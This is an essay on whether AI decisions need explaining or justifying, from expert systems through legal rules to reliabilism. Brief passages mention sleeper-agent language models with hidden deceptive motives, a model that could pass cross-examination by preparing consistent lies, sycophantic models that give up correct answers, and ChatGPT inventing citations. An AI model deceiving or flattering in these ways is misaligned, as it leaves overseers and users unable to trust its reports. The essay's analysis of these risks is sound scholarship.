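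His solution was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the adviser and record its reasons for each step. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) shows how this works for potassium. XPLAIN had a *domain model*, which contained facts about causes. For example, low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a deadly disturbance of the heartbeat. XPLAIN also had *domain principles*, or general methods. One was to lower the dose for patients with a finding that can cause a dangerous change the drug can also cause. XPLAIN searched the domain model for such findings, identified low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a dosing step for each. When a doctor later asked why the adviser needed the potassium level, the adviser could print the chain of causes behind that step.

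The finished adviser checked the potassium level and reduced the dose without reasoning about fibrillation. But the chain of causes was the real reason that step was in the program, so the justification accurately described the program's design, though not what the program did when it ran. A neural network has no comparable record, because nobody chooses its weights for medical reasons.

Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues report in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) that, even for programs written by hand, developers were slow to adopt the approach's successor because they had to supply a lot of abstract knowledge that the system did not need for its own work. Yet when MYCIN's developers surveyed 200 physicians, the physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice. In a later experiment by Ye and Johnson, justifications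 persuaded auditors more than traces did.

### Explanations that depart from the reasoning

Swartout's justifications still depended on how the program was created. Michael Wick and William Thompson reduced that dependence, first in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) and then at length in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). They argue that a good explanation often has to substantially reorganise the system's line of reasoning and add information to support the result.

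In this approach, the expert system solves the problem as before. A separate program then takes the facts of the case and the conclusion, and uses its own knowledge of the subject to build a chain of causes linking them. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls this chain the line of explanation, as opposed to the line of reasoning that the system actually followed. If the system's method is too complicated for a user, the explainer can substitute a simpler one. Wick defends this by noting that human experts remember only fragments of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbooks and other knowledge. He suspects that this freedom is partly why human explanations are so good. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, present a tool that reconstructs possible justifications for whatever part of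 a plan the user questions, without relying on the system's own trace.

An explanation of this kind may be unfaithful and still give the user a good reason to accept the conclusion, provided each step is sound and nothing important is missing. The second condition is harder to meet, because the explainer starts from a conclusion it has to reach, and there are enough medical facts to support many conclusions. For the pneumonia patient with asthma, it could correctly cite youth and normal blood pressure and leave out the one fact that mattered. Much therefore depends on whether the explainer has to address evidence against the conclusion and can report that it found no sound way to reach it. Wick similarly thought that trying to justify a rule a system had learned from experience might well reveal exceptions the system had missed.

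Barzilay and colleagues object on practical grounds that the explainer has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning. But the repetition is an advantage for someone who wants to know whether the conclusion is right. If a separate program can get from the facts to the conclusion using its own knowledge, that is some evidence for the conclusion, whereas a trace only shows how the system reached it.

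### Reasons as beliefs and aims

Neural networks leave no list of rules to rearrange, but Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that people can still explain a network's decisions well enough to assess them. Courts, companies and public authorities usually give reasons in terms of beliefs and aims. For example, a judge passes a lenient sentence because she believes the offender is remorseful and she wants to help him reform. Zerilli proposes to describe models in the same way, taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance. For this, it is enough that something in the network's behaviour plays the part that a belief plays when we interpret a person, and Zerilli does not think the network literally has beliefs.

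Part of Zerilli's argument is that when a model takes over a job from an official, it seems reasonable to hold both to the same standard unless there is a special reason not to. He imagines a council that bans tall buildings. The council could publish scans of its members' brains as they voted, but it would be far more useful to name the two or three considerations that persuaded most of them, such as a wish to protect nearby parks. He adds that brains and deep networks are opaque in much the same way, because in both, a great many processes act at once and no description of their interaction is simpler than the interaction itself.

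Parity alone gives Zerilli's view little support, since people may be too easily satisfied with the reasons that officials give. So he also argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is often sufficient in its own right, if it is short enough to understand and allows a person to predict, much better than by chance, what the model will do with other inputs. The second condition guards against invented reasons, because someone who knows the factors that really produced one decision should be able to use them to predict others.

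Suppose a network assesses prisoners for parole and, according to the explanation, rates them as high risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 for seriousness, if they have many earlier offences, or if they have behaved badly in prison. A well-behaved first offender of 18 whose offence scores 7 should then be rated as low risk, and anyone with access to the network can check whether this happens. If the network turned out to count Hispanic heritage towards a high-risk rating, a prisoner could challenge the decision without knowing anything about weights. Zerilli's other example is a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. Anyone who knows this can dismiss snow as a reason for classifying an animal as a wolf. Zerilli adds that such an explanation gives people who know the field what they need to judge a decision, but does not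 show that the decision is right.

Zerilli disagrees with Rudin about explanations that cite race when a model really uses age and criminal history. He grants that they are somewhat misleading but considers them valuable as long as they predict the model's scores. But a defendant who appealed on the ground that the model used race would probably lose.

How well an explanation must predict a model's behaviour is also unclear. Zerilli suggests that a model's reasons should predict its behaviour at least as well as people's reasons predict theirs, but he admits that it may be impossible to measure how well people's reasons do this. If so, nobody can tell whether a given explanation meets the standard. He also grants that many explanations hold only for cases close to the one they explain and may contradict what the model does elsewhere. Such explanations are therefore of little help when conditions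 change.

Finally, he assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. This is safe to assume of a network that scores prisoners, but the sleeper agents built by Hubinger and colleagues show that one cannot assume it of language models.

Zerilli allows for exceptions. Engineers who want to repair or improve a model need to know more about how it works, and so does anyone whose short explanation fails to predict the model's behavior. When a model relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of, even a detailed explanation of the model may not settle whether to accept its advice. The asthma pattern would be such a case for someone who knew nothing about how hospitals treat asthmatic patients.

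### What doctors need to know

Regina Barzilay, who worked on the 1998 paper about expert systems, later helped develop a neural network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from mammograms. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* she calls the black box problem "a myth". She thinks there are plenty of methods for interpreting a network's results, and she rejects the idea that doctors must understand how a system reaches its decisions before using it. Medicine is full of technology that doctors don't understand, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

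The comparison with MRI holds for the individual doctor, who knows roughly as little about a scanner's physics as about a network's weights. But physicists and engineers do understand scanners, and they can warn doctors that a metal implant will distort the image. Nobody can yet give similar warnings about a risk network based on how it works. MRI therefore shows that users can rely on other people's understanding, but not that doctors would be right to rely on a device no one understands.

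Anna Goldenberg, who is building a model to predict cardiac arrests, takes a more moderate view in the same article. She says doctors do not need to know exactly how a system works, but do need to know how its decisions would compare with their own, so they "throw some cases against the system" and see what happens. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is much more sceptical about the methods Barzilay has in mind. In his experience, people often look through the pictures these methods produce and choose the one that shows what they wanted to see. If he is right, the fact that an explanation makes sense to a doctor is weak evidence that the model used that reasoning, and Goldenberg's doctors are wise to test the system on cases as well.

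### Questioning a model as one questions a person

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematical geneticist, develop this into a general account of trust in a 2026 article for Warwick Business School. They start from the fact that people are black boxes to one another. Nobody can inspect the roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections in another person's brain, or even in their own. People still predict each other, work together and run complex societies by asking for reasons, challenging the answers, and learning over many exchanges whom they can rely on. Chater and Myers conclude that explanation happens between agents and that nobody needs to extract it from brain tissue.

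Chater and Myers acknowledge the obvious objection that a language model may produce a convincing justification with no reliable connection to the computation behind its answer. When a person gives a reason, we assume that it reflects, at least imperfectly, how they reached the decision, because other people have minds much like ours. Chater and Myers reply that people are not so different from models, since much of what we say about our own motives is a plausible story that we make up afterwards without noticing. They argue that human trust works despite this because we cross-examine people and notice when they contradict themselves.

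Chater and Myers propose treating a model as a partner in dialogue. They think users should ask it to justify its answers, ask how an answer would change under a different assumption, compare its answers to related questions, and confront it with contradictions, such as between today's answer and yesterday's. Users should also check whether it stays consistent over a long conversation and not just within a single reply. Developers already test models this way before release, when they try to provoke forbidden behaviour. Chater and Myers want the questioning to continue for as long as people use the model.

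Researchers have tried parts of this before. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, describe an expert system that recorded what its explanations were meant to convey, so that it could clear up misunderstandings when the user asked a follow-up question. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, show why such questions are useful with language models. When ChatGPT summarised one of their papers, it invented the authors' names and added a third dimension, cultural, to a framework that had only two, social and technical. Ehsan, who co-wrote the paper, almost missed the added dimension. Ehsan and Riedl recommend splitting a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. If the model gets those wrong, its answer to the original question is suspect too. They report that such questions have helped users decide which answers to trust.

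### People who invent their reasons

The claim that people make up their reasons has experimental support. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested that it might have influenced them, nearly all denied it.

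In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the words they had learned. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

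Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to outsiders and asked what would influence a person in that situation. The outsiders gave much the same answers as the participants. This suggests that people often explain their own behaviour with the theories they would apply to a stranger, and that they are right when the true cause happens to be a plausible one. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it described how it had added 36 and 59.

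In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. The 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and, in some trials, asked why they had chosen it. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face they had rejected. Participants noticed this immediately in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including everyone who later claimed to have been suspicious raises the detection rate to at most 26%. The reasons participants gave for the wrong face were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they had chosen. One participant claimed to like earrings, although the woman they had originally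 chosen wore none.

These results are good evidence that sincere people can give false reasons, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary life. The experimenters looked for situations in which the real cause was hard to notice or the choice did not matter much. Other psychologists, notably Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, have argued that people give much better reports if they say their thoughts aloud while solving a problem than if they explain themselves afterwards.

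The experiments also complicate the proposal they are supposed to support. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by counting which pairs the shoppers chose. Questioning them did not reveal it, because they denied that position had affected them. Checking that someone's reasons are consistent is not much of a safeguard either. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed some of the statements in a questionnaire about moral issues after people had filled it in. Of 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked, so someone who heard only the argument would have found nothing wrong with it.

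Counterfactual cases are therefore more informative when the user runs them than when the user asks the model about them. A model's answer about what it would say if the patient did not have asthma may be as unreliable as its other statements about itself. If the user instead removes asthma from the record and runs the model again, the result shows what the model does. This is easier with models than with people. One can give a model the same case a thousand times with small changes, and the earlier runs need not affect the later ones, whereas a doctor who sees the same patient twice will remember the first answer and try to be consistent.

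### Where the comparison with people fails

In other ways people are easier to judge than models, because human minds are alike and one ability is a good sign of another. A pupil who can clearly explain how to carry the 1 can almost always add long numbers, but Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same explanation without using the method. Chater and Myers mention the shared make-up of human minds as a limit of their comparison, and answer that people also invent reasons. That deals with only part of the problem. Even when a person's stated reason is invented, the listener usually has a fair idea of what that person can do and wants, which the listener would have to find out from scratch with a model.

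A doctor who gives false reasons for a treatment may also be sued or lose the right to practise, and knows this when answering a colleague's questions. MYCIN's developers thought that doctors needed explanations because doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice. Punishing the hospital or company behind a model may lead it to test the model more thoroughly, but does not make the model's answers the kind of commitment that a doctor makes.

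A doctor also has a track record. She has passed examinations and treated other patients, and her colleagues know when she tends to be overconfident. A model can build a track record far more quickly, since it may handle more patients in a week than a doctor sees in a lifetime. But its developer can replace it with a new version at any time, and users may then be relying on experience with a different system. The continuous questioning that Chater and Myers recommend would help, as long as users repeat it after each change.

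Some of the signs of trustworthiness they list are ambiguous in a model. They want it to respond to challenges and correct itself when prompted, but a model that has learned to please its users may do both, and give up a correct answer as readily as a wrong one. To find out whether the model is responding to evidence, a user would also have to challenge some of its correct answers and see whether it keeps them.

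Chater and Myers concede that a capable system, human or artificial, could pass all their checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter, and that a coherent one might be trying to deceive us. Cross-examination works best on those who invent their reasons on the spot, since such reasons are likely to conflict eventually. A deceiver can prepare for the questions and give consistent answers. Chater and Myers therefore think research into a model's internal mechanisms still matters a great deal for safety. They claim only that, for practical trust, it may matter more whether a system stays coherent and responds well when people challenge it.

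## The view that the decision must be justified, not the model explained

Chater and Myers want users to question the model. A patient who is low on a waiting list for a kidney may want something else, namely to know whether it is right that other patients come first. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that this calls for a justification of the decision, and that explaining the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

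1. An explanation of a decision should give the motivating reason for it, the one that actually moved whoever or whatever decided.
2. Post hoc methods promise such reasons for the outputs of opaque models but cannot supply them.
3. A justification needs only normative reasons, which count in favour of a decision however it came about. People can supply these without looking inside the model.
4. What matters to the people affected by a decision is whether it is justified.
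5. So people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Babic and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of reason with John, who thinks he may have caught a disease carried in the blood. He donates blood so that the transfusion service will test it, because he can't be bothered to see his doctor. This explains why he gave blood but does not justify it, since his doctor could have done the same test without putting other patients at risk. Conversely, someone who gives blood only to impress a colleague has an excellent reason to donate, but that reason does not explain why they did.

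The second step of the argument concerns post hoc methods such as LIME. Suppose a bank's model refuses Steve a loan. LIME builds a simple model that would also have refused Steve, and reports its weights as the explanation. It would report different weights for another applicant, Stacey, because each simple model approximates the bank's model only for applicants similar to the one being explained. Babic and colleagues therefore call such an explanation a rationalisation.

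They make the same criticism of SHAP, another widely used method, which borrows a rule for dividing shared costs. Suppose Alice and Bob share a ride that costs 20 dollars, and Alice gets better prices because of her customer rating. If she books first, the ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob books first, it costs 15 dollars and adding Alice costs 5. Each person's share is the average of what they add in the two orders:

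Alice: (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.50
Bob: (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.50

SHAP divides the model's score for an applicant among the facts about that applicant. The shares depend on the model, so they are not made up, but the model need not do anything that corresponds to the averaging SHAP uses to calculate them.

This is a fair objection to treating such lists as the model's own reasons, but it does not show that nobody can find those reasons. The preeclampsia experiment by Lindsey and colleagues gave good evidence of what had led to a model's output. Their method usually gave no such insight, however, so for now the second step holds for most predictions of large models. Babic and colleagues favour readable models for critical decisions, but doubt that such models can handle images, text or large medical records.

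### Paracetamol, a red sports car and an appeal court

The claim that trust does not require understanding rests partly on the example of paracetamol. Doctors have relied on it for decades, although researchers still do not fully know how it relieves pain. People trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that supervise them. The example supports the part of the argument about reliability better than the part about justification, because a painkiller does not make decisions that need justifying, such as ranking patients or turning them down.

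To show that understanding is not sufficient either, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program for allocating organs. It weighs accepted factors properly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the program would trust it less. But the example also counts in favour of understanding, because reading the program is how people would discover that it was already untrustworthy. Someone who saw only the resulting allocations would have to think of comparing patients by the colour of their cars to find the flaw.

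Their main analogy is with appeal courts. An American appeal court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. It does not try to discover the judge's real motives. The appeal judges may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is too fond of the police, but they review the written opinion as it stands. Several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same result, and judges may not know their own motives anyway.

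In a footnote, Babic and colleagues grant that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. This concession is important because a bribed judge can write a flawless opinion, so the fault in the decision lies outside the stated reasons. Courts can usually ignore motives because other rules deal with them, such as those against judges hearing cases in which they have a personal interest. The trial judge also wrote the opinion and has to stand by it. A network writes no opinion, so someone at the hospital or bank has to find reasons for a decision they may not have made.

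Babic and colleagues give the example of Tom, a patient who is low in the queue for a kidney. The reasons for his place would include how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he could expect compared with other patients. Some limits may also apply whatever the consequences, such as never considering a patient's race or religion. Babic and colleagues want people to do this reasoning, because facts about what most people prefer do not settle what is right. They would not require a justification for every automated decision, such as each of the thousands of predictions a trading program makes in a day, but someone refused scarce medical care may have a right to one. In cases between these two, people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal against a judgment.

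### The decision and whoever makes it

Babic and colleagues present their view as a way to carry out a proposal by the philosopher Scott Robbins. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) objects to the principle that AI must be explainable, which Microsoft, Google and many others had adopted in some form. He thinks the requirement for an explanation applies to a decision, not to whoever makes it. His daughter has to explain herself if she hits her brother, but nothing is wrong if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. It would therefore be odd to require that children be explainable in general.

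This view implies that many uses of opaque models need no explanation. Robbins gives the example of a program that detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. It is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He thinks people should judge it by its accuracy alone, because at worst it misses a case that the operator might have missed anyway. This is a little optimistic, since an operator who has come to rely on the program may stop listening for the signs. But the view also implies that refusing a loan requires an explanation, even when a person makes the decision.

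Robbins only partly supports this view, however. He imagines a chess player who makes the best possible move because it leaves the board looking balanced. The move is justified, but nobody should ask this player for advice. Similarly, a program may correctly flag someone as a dangerous criminal because of the person's race, which does not justify the flag. For decisions that can harm people, Robbins wants to know which considerations actually contributed. He agrees with Babic and colleagues that opaque models cannot provide these, but concludes that such models should not make those decisions.

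He adds that explanations are useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. He argues that anyone who knows this could program the decision by hand and would not need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that a person may know the right considerations without knowing how much weight to give each. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and an admission test, but still need a model to find the combination that best identifies talented students.

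### Refused applicants in France

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, treat a justification as addressed to the person affected by the decision, rather than to anyone who might judge it. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach agreement by exchanging arguments, and on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who judged arguments by whether they persuade their audience. On their account, an explanation reports what happened when the decision was made, while a justification gives reasons that the recipient can accept as legitimate. "Your income is below our threshold" explains the refusal of a loan. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to say why it has a threshold, for example to keep people from taking on debts they cannot afford.

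Tajouri and colleagues distinguish four ways to do either. One can appeal to sound technical work, to laws and moral norms, to values that the recipient shares, or to the outcome of a genuine exchange of arguments. They apply this to university admissions in France, where most school leavers apply through a national platform called Parcoursup. Its predecessor sometimes drew lots between equally good candidates, which the country's highest administrative court found had no legal basis. Parcoursup uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which looks for a stable matching, in which no student and course would both prefer each other to their assigned match.

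Applicants file about 23,000 appeals a year with the regional authorities, and a single department may receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons. Many get a standard reply. Tajouri and colleagues find that all four kinds of justification fail. The technical help explains the platform but doesn't tell applicants what they want to know, which is which courses they should have applied for. The ministry says the system is legal, but applicants object that good students deserve a place on the course they want. Families complain that the process is inhuman, and hardly anyone gets to argue their case with the people who decided.

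The main complaint has little to do with the choice of algorithm. A matching procedure takes the universities' judgements of their applicants as input, and departments make these judgements by their own criteria, some by hand and some with local programs. An applicant could understand the Gale–Shapley algorithm perfectly and still not know why a department preferred someone else.

According to a book the study cites, the rules forbid universities to select master's students by grades, but the director of one law programme admitted that they do so in practice. The platform tells a refused applicant that their level was "satisfactory" whereas those admitted were "excellent". If the director is right, this statement conceals the real reason for the decision, which is worse than justifying it poorly.

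Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge that people can use justifications in this way. They imagine a company that rejects applicants from poorer districts and says it hires nearby residents to support the local economy. Many people would accept that reason, while some disappointed applicants would probably reject any reason for turning them down, so a recipient's response doesn't show whether a justification is good.

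### Good reasons and forbidden grounds

The company's story points to the main difficulty for this view. A bank may refuse a loan to someone with a low income and heavy debts, which are good reasons to refuse, even though its model actually produced the refusal because of the applicant's race. If a justification needs only normative reasons, the bank can truthfully justify the refusal by citing the income and debts, without mentioning race.

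Babic and colleagues describe a queue for kidneys with 50 white patients, who are in their fifties and in poor health, and 50 Black patients, who are in their twenties and in good health. The model ranks all the white patients first, and Tom, one of the Black patients, comes 57th. They find it hard to see how this order could be justified, but consider the defence that a lottery produced it. They leave open whether a fair procedure can justify such an outcome, and suspect that it depends on the context.

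A fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws, so nobody should accept this defence without proof that a lottery took place. A rule of treating the sickest first would be a better defence, because it would produce exactly this division. But a rule of treating white patients first would produce the same division, so one has to know which rule the model followed to decide whether the queue is just.

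Babic and colleagues accept something close to this. They describe a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may stand if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not if the hospital's measure overlooks illness in Black patients. And if race must never enter into a decision, as they suggest for decisions about kidneys, someone has to find out whether it did. Their theory therefore needs some facts about motivating reasons, though far fewer than a full account of the computation would contain.

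One reply is that people can get these facts by running the model again with a changed input. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider Kenji, a job applicant whom a model rejects. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he had been white. The company may prefer to tell him only about the experience. Huang and Grote argue that the fact about race entitles him to demand that the company reconsider, even if race was not the main reason for the rejection.

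Such tests can miss unfair treatment. A model may treat white men better than everyone else without favouring white women or Black men, so one has to test combinations as well, and five yes-or-no characteristics already have 31. If race is not an input, testers cannot change it, though the model may still use an applicant's postcode to similar effect. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, also point out that a dependence on race does not prove unfair treatment, because developers sometimes include race to make a model's errors fall more equally on different groups. Huang and Grote propose that applicants should be able to put a limited number of questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. This would cost money, and too many queries could let someone reconstruct the model or extract private data.

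### The policy and the case

Even a model that uses only proper grounds can go wrong in a single case. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. The bank's policy may be reasonable, but justifying it would not tell her that the figure is wrong. In another example, a model predicts that Yaojun will have chronic fatigue because he is a vegan, and vegans often lack iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of people, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%.

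Huang and Grote therefore reserve the word "justification" for the use of a model on a whole population, and treat the ability to contest one decision separately. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, similarly argues that information about a system's aims, tests and biases lets people object to the system, but that they need to know the reasoning in their own case to challenge it. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, add that a prisoner cannot present mitigating circumstances to a risk-scoring system. On their view, reliability can justify believing a model's output, but using that output against someone also requires that the person can contest it and that someone is accountable for its use.

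Loi and colleagues offer the most developed reply. They want a model's owner to publish its goal, how its developers made that goal measurable, and how well the model achieves it. For a face recognition system at a stadium, this would include whether the developers treated turning away a harmless fan as equally bad as admitting a terrorist, a choice security experts might well dispute. They also want the owner to prove that it applies the same model to everyone.

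Loi and colleagues then borrow an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. If institutions are just and officials run them impartially, the results are just, whatever they are. Likewise, if a model's design is justified and its owner applies it consistently, every decision is justified procedurally, including those that rest on a wrong prediction. Someone denied a loan they would have repaid has no more right to an exception than anyone else, because the model could not serve its purpose if everyone got one. They imagine a hospital that draws lots for a scarce treatment but skips the draw when the head physician's son needs it. The hospital wrongs the other patients even though the lottery itself is fair. They note that it is technically possible to prove that a decision followed a fixed rule without revealing the rule. Retraining a model changes the rule, so its owner should announce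 and justify the change too.

This answers the complaint that justifying a policy does not show that this case was handled under it. It does not help Aisha, because the bank applied its usual rule to her but used a wrong figure. Her problem is simple to remedy. As Huang and Grote recommend, the bank should show applicants the data it holds on them and ask whether the data are correct. Yaojun's problem is harder, because checking the data or the rule would not reveal it. He has to learn that the model counted his diet against him before he can explain why it should not have.

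Buijsman thinks that the final decision must be explainable, and that opaque models may support it as long as a person can explain it without referring to the models' output. If that person really decides for the reasons they state, the normative reason is also the motivating one, which removes the gap between the two that is otherwise a problem for this view. But this rules out having the model propose a decision and an official merely approve it, since the official's reasons could easily be an afterthought.

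### What the law requires

In an earlier article, *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen opposed making explainability a legal requirement because the usual explanation methods often cannot guide people's actions. Lawmakers have nevertheless required several kinds of explanation.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them, and a right to contest the decision. Tajouri and colleagues note that fully automated decisions are fairly rare. The EU's Court of Justice widened the category in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as a fully automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

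In February 2025 the court explained what "meaningful information" means, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the person is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied, including which of their data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, and neither is a description of every step. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the person's interest in access against the agency's interest in secrecy.

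The ruling thus requires the agency to disclose the factors it actually used and how they affected the outcome, but not the computation. Giving good reasons that played no part in the score would not be enough. The agency does not have to show that its score was fair, although the court wanted people to have the information partly so that they could dispute the result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and lending. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation must also cover what actually happened, but it concerns the decision as a whole, as Robbins and Buijsman would want, and the organisation need not describe the computation.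 The main elements could include the decision-maker's own reasons, though the article does not require those reasons to be good. Tajouri and colleagues observe that the Act never defines "explanation" and avoids the word "justification".

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for the systems Article 86 covers, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would keep the date of Article 86 but postpone the section that defines which systems are high-risk. A company could argue that the right in Article 86 depends on that definition and so cannot apply before it does.

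Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. It may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary on the rule says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help.

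The rule makes no exception for complicated models, so a lender that uses a neural network has to work out which factors mattered most. SHAP is an obvious tool for this. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, an applicant's risk score starts at an average of 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The final score is 0.8, and the application is refused. The lender would report the defaults and the income as its reasons. The law requires the actual reasons, but if Babic and colleagues are right about SHAP, the lender could be reporting factors that did not determine the score.

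Regulation B does not require lenders to justify their decisions, however. According to the commentary, a lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car if it was a principal reason for refusing credit, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not say how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

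## The view that a tested record is enough

The age of an applicant's car may help predict who repays a loan even if nobody can say why. A lender who has checked the pattern on thousands of past loans has some reason to rely on it. Defenders of tested records think such a check, done properly, is reason enough. On their view, a doctor may rely on a model that offers no rationale and whose computation nobody understands, as long as it has been accurate under the conditions in which the doctor uses it.

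"Judicious testing should be enough," says Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He compares a tested model to a weather forecast, which people act on without caring how it was made. But he wants the law to require a causal explanation when an automated decision denies someone bail, a loan or housing. His claim is therefore about predictions that help someone decide, and he disagrees less with people who want decisions justified than the quotation suggests.

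### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London defended this view in detail in 2019. He starts from Aristotle's remark that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory. Someone who knows that lean meat is healthy, but not which meats are lean, may feed a patient less well than someone who has simply learned that chicken is healthy. Structural engineers have both kinds of knowledge, so they can calculate what a bridge will bear and explain each of their choices. London argues that people wrongly expect the same of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods.

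Babic and colleagues make the same point with paracetamol, and London adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until a series of trials disproved it. The theory behind high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for late-stage breast cancer also proved false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because participants, who were at high risk of lung cancer, developed it more often if they took the supplements. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though presumably researchers had a plausible explanation of how each would work.

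London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing is a better reason to rely on a model than an explanation is. He calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice". A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is simpler will miss diagnoses it could have made.

The argument is strong against anyone who trusts a model because its reasoning sounds medically sensible, but weaker against someone who wants to know what the model relies on. Theories about cancer misled surgeons, but that doesn't show that a correct account of a program would mislead anyone. London replies that such an account may be of little use. If a model associates a negative cocaine test with a return to hospital, knowing this does not help doctors keep the patient at home. But doctors who know it have a reason to be careful with the model in a hospital that rarely tests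 for cocaine.

The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard. A drug trial assigns treatment at random and counts how many patients recover, while developers often test a model only by comparing its predictions with old records. London accepts the higher standard and wants hospitals to use a model only for the task it was tested on. The testing should include data from several places and a trial against standard care, with regular checks afterwards. Like Lasko and colleagues, he traces the trouble in the pneumonia case to how people meant to use the model. Even so, a pill contains the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on local scanners, laboratories and record-keeping.

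### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends it to machine learning.

Durán begins by defining the view he opposes. According to justification by transparency, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output just in case

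(a) someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to the output, and (b) the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm really took that path.

According to computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. The algorithm must tend to produce true outputs in new cases as well as past ones.

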